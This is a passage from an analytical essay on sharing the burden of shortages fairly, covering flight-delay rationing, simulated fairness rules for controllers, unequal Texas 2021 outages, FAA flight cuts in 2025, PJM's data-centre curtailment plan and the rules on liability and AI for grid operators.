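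*Ground Delay Program Planning Under Uncertainty Based on the Ration-by-Distance Principle* shows that, under certain assumptions, giving long flights priority for landing slots minimises total expected delay. Bad weather often clears early, and short flights still on the ground can then leave at once, whereas a long flight has already taken its delay. The extreme version of this rule does poorly on equity, so the paper recommends a constrained version.

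A fairness rule can also raise costs and still produce an unfair result. Hall and colleagues simulated households with batteries on a network with limited line capacity, run by a controller that plans several hours ahead and replans after each step. Total cost was 4% higher under the Nash rule than under the least-cost rule, and 13% higher under the worst-off-first rule. Yet when line capacity fell, the worst-off-first rule placed a greater burden on the hardest-hit household than the least-cost rule did. Each plan was fair over its whole horizon, but the controller carried out only the first step before replanning.

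### Why repeated shortages need a record

A rule that seems reasonable for one shortage can be hard to defend after ten. The least-total-harm rule cuts district A by 30 MW every time, so after ten one-hour shortages A has lost 300 megawatt-hours and the other districts have lost nothing. Tossing a coin between two districts is fair in advance, but there is a one-in-four chance that the same district will lose all of the first three tosses.

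Counting past losses can leave everyone better off. In an example from Hall and colleagues, a controller assigns a task twice. Each time, one of two people can do it alone and bear a burden of 10, or they can share it and bear 8 each. A controller that protects the worst-off person each time splits the task, so each person bears 16 in total. A controller that considers both occasions together lets them take turns, so each bears 10.

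Hall and colleagues tested versions of the worst-off-first rule on a simulated transit operator that divides four spare buses each day between a city and a suburb, while demand in the city varies. They ran each version for 1,000 simulated weeks. Planning for average demand gave the two areas nearly equal benefits in a typical week but left a large gap when the city was busy every day of the week. A controller that kept a running total of what each area had received left a much smaller gap in both kinds of week.

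The record of past losses can be one number per household or district, which the controller adds to the loss from its next decision. Without it, a controller that replans repeatedly may never deliver the power it postpones. In the household simulation, one plan gave a consumer no grid power at first and made up for it later. Since the controller carries out only the first step of each plan, the consumer might never receive any. Learned controllers also need the running total, because standard methods such as Q-learning add up rewards over time and can't directly optimize for every form of fairness.

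The operator has to decide what to record and for how long. Counting hours is easy but gives a cold night the same weight as a mild one. Hall and colleagues suggest that a society might want older losses to count for less, since a cut from ten years ago should probably not affect today's decision.

Using later outages to even out the harm between districts can be a mistake. Suppose A has suffered 30 units of harm in one shortage and an identical one follows. To equalize total harm across the districts, the operator would have to cut A by about 5 MW, B by 18 and C by 7. The second shortage would then cause 76 units of harm, including 35 to people with medical equipment, instead of the 30 caused by cutting A again. Cutting A again and compensating its residents for both outages would do much less harm, provided that money can make up for what they lost.

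## Who has borne the cost, and who decides

An operator can compensate people for a shortage only if it knows who lost service and for how long. Researchers studying the Texas outages of February 2021 had to reconstruct this information from surveys, satellite images and phone signals, and they disagree about part of it.

### Unequal outages in Texas

The University of Houston surveyed 1,500 people in ERCOT's territory soon after the storm and found that 69% had lost power at some point that week, for an average of 42 hours. If the outages had been shared equally, everyone would have lost power for about 29 hours.

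*Frozen Out in Texas* (Carvallo, Hsu, Shah and Taneja, 2021) compared satellite images of the state's lights during the blackout with images from ordinary nights. Areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to go dark as mostly white areas, whatever their income. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm of 2021* (Lee, Maron and Mostafavi, 2022) covered only Harris County, which includes Houston. It used drops in phone activity as a sign of outages, and found longer and more widespread outages in both minority and low-income areas.

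The two studies therefore agree about race but not about income. Race and income overlap in Texas, so the effect attributed to each depends on the area studied and the statistical method. The studies also used different data to detect outages. A satellite passes once a night, so it can miss an outage that ends before then, and snow or a lit car park can make a street of dark homes look bright. Phone activity covers the whole day, but it also falls when people leave for a hotel. If richer households left more often, the phone data would understate the gap between rich and poor areas.

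Neither study used the utilities' own switching records, which would show when each circuit was off and why. The evidence that minority areas fared worse is fairly strong, because two unrelated methods led to the same conclusion, but the evidence on the cause is weak. Control room operators chose circuits from prepared lists, and nothing suggests that those lists mentioned race.

### How a hospital spares its neighbours

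A list can produce unequal outages without mentioning anyone's race or income. A distribution circuit leaves a substation and often supplies a thousand or more homes and businesses. To shed load, the utility usually opens the switch at the substation, which cuts off the whole circuit. If the circuit supplies a hospital, the utility leaves the switch closed, so the flats and restaurants on the same circuit also keep their power. Much of downtown Austin kept its power in 2021 for this reason, while homes elsewhere in the city froze.

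Suppose a city has 50 circuits in the west and 50 in the east. The utility doesn't switch off circuits that serve hospitals, police stations and other critical sites, and there are 20 of these in the west but only 10 in the east. It has to keep 40 circuits off at any time and rotates the outages evenly among the other 70, so each of those is off 57% of the time.

| Part of the city | Protected circuits | Switchable circuits | Average share of time without power |
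|---|---|---|---|
| West | 20 | 30 | 34% |
| East | 10 | 40 | 46% |

The east has fewer hospitals than the west, which is already a disadvantage, and because of this it also gets a third more outage. A learned controller working from the same list would have to repeat the pattern, however well it was trained. The utility could reduce the gap by installing switches further along the protected circuits, so that it could cut off a hospital's neighbours while keeping the hospital connected. It could also count the hours lost in each district and cut the west's switchable circuits more often, though that would be hard on people in the west who don't live near a hospital.

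### Fewer flights in November 2025

In November 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to reduce domestic flights at 40 busy airports because it was short of controllers. The airports included Atlanta, Chicago O'Hare, Los Angeles and the three main New York airports. The agency was already about 3,500 controllers below its staffing target when a federal shutdown began on 1 October. Controllers then had to work without pay, and a growing number stayed away.

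| Date | Planned cut | Cut in force |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 4% | 4% |
| 11 November | 6% | 6% |
| 13 November | 8% | 6% |
| 14 November | 10% | 6% |
| 15 November | 10% | 3% |
| 17 November | 10% | None |

The shutdown ended late on 12 November, and the FAA froze the cut at 6% as controllers returned. The agency counted 81 staffing shortages at its facilities on 8 November and one on 16 November.

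This was admission control by a fixed percentage that officials set, and each airline chose which of its own flights to cancel. United's chief executive told employees that the company would protect long-haul international and hub-to-hub flights and make its cuts mainly on regional routes. This inconveniences the fewest passengers per cancelled flight, but it concentrates the cuts on small towns. Suppose an airline runs 60 flights with 180 seats each and 40 flights to small towns with 50 seats each, and must cancel 10. If it cancels only the small ones, it loses about 4% of its seats, while the small towns lose a quarter of their flights.

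Passengers whose flights were cancelled could get a full refund if they chose not to travel, even on a non-refundable ticket, but nobody compensated them for their lost time. Airlines did not have to pay for hotels or meals, because the cause was outside their control. Delta later estimated its loss from the shutdown at about $200 million. Members of Congress, whose failure to agree on a budget had caused the shutdown, paid nothing. Controllers received their back pay, and the Department of Transportation gave $10,000 bonuses to 776 controllers and technicians with perfect attendance.

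### PJM's plan to cut new data centres first

PJM's dispute is about a power shortage that has not fully arrived. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. The auction for the year starting in June 2027 fell 6.6 gigawatts short of the reliability requirement, according to a June order from FERC (2026), the federal regulator. That is about 4% of the peak demand PJM met in July 2026. The requirement includes a margin for breakdowns and extreme weather, so missing it makes blackouts more likely but not certain.

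In August PJM asked FERC to approve an Interim Resource Adequacy Service. The filing (PJM, 2026) defines a new large load as one that begins service after 1 June 2027, or an existing site that grows past the size limit after that date. Canary Media gives the limit as 50 MW. Such a customer could connect without waiting for new power plants, but PJM could have the customer's supply reduced in an emergency. To avoid this, the customer would have to bring new capacity at least equal to its own peak demand. A data centre that needs 300 MW and brings 200 MW would have 100 MW exposed to cuts. PJM would discount a plant's capacity for the times it is likely to be unavailable, so 200 MW of solar panels would cover much less than 200 MW of demand.

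The cuts would come before PJM called on customers who are paid to reduce their use. Power Magazine quotes Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning at PJM, describing "a new step" that comes "prior to impacting existing customers". Dispatchers would use it only if reserves were still short after earlier measures. A data centre could respond by pausing work or starting its own generators. PJM dispatchers, not a learned controller, would give the order, and Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* explains that they would specify an amount for each zone. States and local distribution companies would decide which customers in the zone to cut.

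PJM also wanted to leave these customers out of the demand it buys capacity for, starting in 2029/30, and household advocates cared about this part at least as much. In *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, a post for the Illinois consumer group Citizens Utility Board, Chilsen (2026) argues that PJM doesn't need to buy capacity for a data centre it will cut during a shortage, and that buying it raises the price for everyone else. The group estimates that data centres cost consumers $29.4 billion in recent auctions. That is about $440 for each of the 67 million people PJM's grid serves, although businesses pay part of it.

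### The arguments for and against

US law forbids grid operators to discriminate unduly between customers, so PJM had to explain why a data centre that opens in July 2027 should lose power before one that opened in May. PJM argues in its filing that new large loads are a separate class, in a different position from other customers. They could avoid the cuts by bringing capacity, and the rule would apply only in years when new large loads that hadn't done so had caused a shortfall. PJM also pointed to a similar service at the Southwest Power Pool, and to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House initiative whose signatories promise to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need. By July 2026, 38 data-centre companies had signed it, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

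Opponents had criticised an earlier version in 2025. In comments that PJM (2025) published anonymously, one utility objected to penalising a class of customers "based solely on their size and when they showed up". It also said that mandatory curtailment would conflict with many utilities' legal duty to serve everyone, and that a voluntary scheme would push data centres into building redundant backup. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, also called that version discriminatory.

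The objection has some force, since 50,000 new homes can add as much to a shortage as one 50 MW data centre, and PJM's rule would not apply to them. But the homes are added one at a time and have thousands of separate owners, who could not jointly commission a power station. A company planning a data centre knows its demand years ahead and can contract for supply, which seems a better reason to treat it differently than size alone.

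PJM's independent market monitor wanted a stricter rule that would keep large loads in a queue until the power plants and lines to serve them exist, but FERC denied its complaint, RTO Insider reports. The monitor's rule was a form of admission control, whereas PJM proposed load shedding. Admission control would protect existing customers better, because a data centre that is not connected can't cause an emergency. But it would keep the data centre idle all year to avoid a few dozen difficult hours, if the Duke University estimate of those hours is roughly right.

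FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October, finding that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, Utility Dive). US states regulate service to individual customers, while FERC regulates wholesale power and long-distance transmission. PJM had tried to respect that division by letting states choose which customers' power to cut. The problem may be that PJM had already limited each state's choice to its new data centres.

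FERC kept two small parts of the plan, according to *Strike Two* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026). One appears to be a registry of large loads, since *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026) reports that PJM will change how it tracks very large users. A state that wants to write its own curtailment rule will need a registry, though a registry doesn't protect anyone from an outage.

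*Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM* (2026), by the household advocates Consumers for Better Grid, argues that the ruling contradicted the White House pledge and condemned the region to another year of high prices. The advocates also distrust PJM because, they say, energy companies dominate its membership and voted to keep a veto over the states. FERC had told PJM in July to reform its governance by the end of September or have reforms imposed on it. Howland's *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September* (2026) found broad support for a more independent board and more influence for states.

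State officials are also fighting PJM over who pays for equipment. *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that the state's consumer advocate complained to FERC that Maryland customers were paying for transmission lines needed by data centres but not by those customers. Advocates from five states said that a June FERC order on large loads had left the cost of network upgrades unresolved.

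The Texas legislature settled a similar question with a June 2025 law that requires new users of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when it is shedding load. Most of ERCOT's grid lies outside FERC's jurisdiction, so one legislature could write the rule. In PJM, each of the 13 states can adopt a different rule or none.

### Emergency orders and a shrinking forecast

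Four days after FERC's decision, the Department of Energy temporarily granted PJM part of its request. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports that the department authorised PJM to direct large customers to use their backup power if needed. This was one of nine such orders the department had issued by October under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary act in an emergency without the usual tariff process.

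The orders cover existing data centres, while PJM's plan covered only new ones. They also shift some of the burden to people who live near the generators, most of which burn diesel. Under section 202(c), an operator isn't liable for breaking an environmental rule to comply with an order. An order that conflicts with such rules expires within 90 days unless the department renews it. This arrangement is reasonable for a heat wave but a poor basis for planning, since nobody can tell in 2026 whether a future secretary will issue an order in 2029.

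PJM also planned a special purchase of new capacity, which it calls a reliability backstop. Azhar (2026) reports in *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power* that Maryland's consumer advocate warned the purchase could cost the state's customers up to $562 million over the long term. PJM had meant to take offers from 30 September to 21 October. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay. PJM postponed the purchase, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*.

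*PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported on 3 November that utilities had since lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could fall from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, a cut of up to 91%. If PJM had signed contracts for the full amount in October, customers might have spent years paying for 6,170 MW that the utilities no longer expected to need.

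The new forecasts may be more accurate, since developers often apply to several utilities for the same data centre. But a utility also has a reason to forecast less demand when it may have to pay for what it forecasts. PJM can't easily tell which reason explains the lower forecasts until the data centres open or don't. If the forecasts are too low, PJM will have bought too little capacity.

On 16 November PJM and other grid operators filed further proposals with FERC. PJM wants to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. PJM's joint review could reveal a mismatch between supply and demand before a data centre connects, but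 it would not decide who loses power if the mismatch happens anyway.

### Who answers for an automated cut

A legislature or regulator sets or approves the rule for automated power cuts, a vendor writes the software, and an operator decides when to use it and with what data. A sensible way to assign responsibility is to ask whose decision was wrong.

| What went wrong | Who should answer first | Example |
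|---|---|---|
| The rule favoured the wrong people | The legislature or regulator that set or approved it | Exempting whole circuits to protect a hospital |
| The software did not follow its specification | The vendor | The British flight-plan program that confused two places |
| The software was sound but had bad data or too few staff behind it | The operator | Waymo's remote staff during the blackout |

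More than one row can apply. In the British case, the supplier had missed a requirement, but NATS, the air traffic company, also took more than four hours to call the supplier. An operator that buys its software from someone else should still share the blame for a failure, because only the operator can test the fallback under its own conditions.

The law often assigns responsibility differently, and Texas residents have found it hard to hold anyone liable even for power cuts that people ordered. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects government bodies from most claims for damages. Later that year a state appeals court held that companies generating wholesale power owed no legal duty to the households that used it. In 2025 the Texas Supreme Court dismissed one type of claim against the companies that own the power lines, but let residents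 rewrite their gross negligence claims.

A learned controller would make such a claim harder to prove. Gross negligence depends on what someone knew and disregarded, and a court can read an operator's phone log from the night of 15 February 2021. If a trained model had chosen the circuits, residents would need its inputs, the version in use and the limits set on it. The operator would have to store these at the time, because a retrained model may not make the same choice.

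Vendors face more liability in Europe. A revised EU directive on product liability, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. People can claim for death, injury and damage to their property without proving that the maker was careless, though they still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A family whose heating controller failed could have a claim, but the directive doesn't cover the time a commuter loses to a three-hour delay.

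### What reliability and AI rules leave out

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for grids in the United States and much of Canada, and FERC approves and enforces the US ones. After the Texas emergency, NERC revised EOP-011, its standard for emergency plans. Operators must now limit the overlap between the circuits they cut manually and those that serve critical loads, and must identify and prioritise the gas facilities that power stations depend on. These rules address the mistake of cutting power to gas wells during a gas shortage.

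The standard protects the grid as a whole and does not regulate fairness among customers. An operator could comply while cutting off the same neighbourhood in every emergency. The standard also does not require anyone to publish which circuits were off, or for how long, broken down by income or race. State regulators could require this, and the utilities already have most of the data. In July, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’* that FERC has set deadlines for new reliability standards covering data centres.

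The EU's AI Act deals more directly with learned controllers. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Such a system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose and cope as well as possible with faults and errors. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. People must also be able to oversee the system and stop it.

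These duties would not cover most of the degraded modes now in service. The Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so under-frequency relays fall outside it. Railways, aircraft and road vehicles come mainly under their own safety laws, and few of the Act's provisions apply to them directly. An AI tool that plans power plant maintenance could cause a shortage months later without being a safety component.

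The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts critical infrastructure from two provisions that could help people who lose service. One requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The other gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI. Under this law, a person can therefore ask why an AI system refused them a loan, but not why one disconnected their district. There may be good security reasons for not publishing a grid's weak points, but an operator can still tell residents after the event which rule it applied to them.

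An amendment in force since July postponed the start of the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. Systems already on the market when the duties start are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly. A utility that installs a learned controller in early 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the robustness requirements.

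### Should those who underbuild pay?

Customers lose power when too few power stations are built, even though they neither forecast demand nor decide how many to build. One remedy is to make whoever built too few pay for the outages.

Suppose a company can build a 100 MW plant for $10 million a year. Without it, the grid will be 100 MW short for 20 hours a year, and each megawatt-hour that customers lose costs them $10,000. The plant would prevent $20 million of harm a year, so it is worth building. But a company that pays for the plant and not for the outages saves $10 million by leaving it unbuilt. If the company has to compensate customers, it bears the cost of its decision either way, and building is cheaper. If the expected shortage is only five hours, the harm is $5 million, and the company will rightly leave the plant unbuilt and pay compensation instead.

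PJM already penalizes power plant owners who promise that their plants will be available and then fail to deliver. After a winter storm in December 2022, it charged them about $1.8 billion, which a settlement later cut by about a third. But those owners had accepted money for a specific promise. No company has promised to build the 6,600 MW that were missing from the 2027/28 auction, so there is no obvious party to charge.

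Developers contributed to that shortage by planning data centres faster than anyone could build power plants, and local objections and slow grid studies held up new supply. PJM also capped auction prices after Pennsylvania's governor complained about rising bills. The cap helped households immediately but weakened the incentive to build. PJM has no shareholders to absorb a penalty. If a court fined it, PJM would recover the money from its members, and they would recover much of it from their customers, the people the fine was supposed to compensate.

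Penalties can also cause overbuilding. A utility that pays for every outage and can pass construction costs on to its customers will forecast high and build too much. The backstop purchase was nearly an expensive example of this. Whoever supplies a forecast should therefore pay part of the cost of forecasting too high or too low. A new data centre, for example, could put down a deposit that it loses if it never opens. If it does open, it could be required to bring capacity or accept cuts, as PJM's rejected plan proposed.

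Financial penalties are less effective against public bodies, since taxpayers fund both the service and the penalty. Passengers in November 2025 would have gained little from suing the FAA over a years-old shortage of controllers and a shutdown that Congress caused. Their remedy is mostly political, and voters can use it only if they know which decision caused the shortage. Compensation from private companies also has limits. A payment of $10,000 per megawatt-hour may be fair to a factory that stops for an afternoon, but it can't compensate someone who died of cold.
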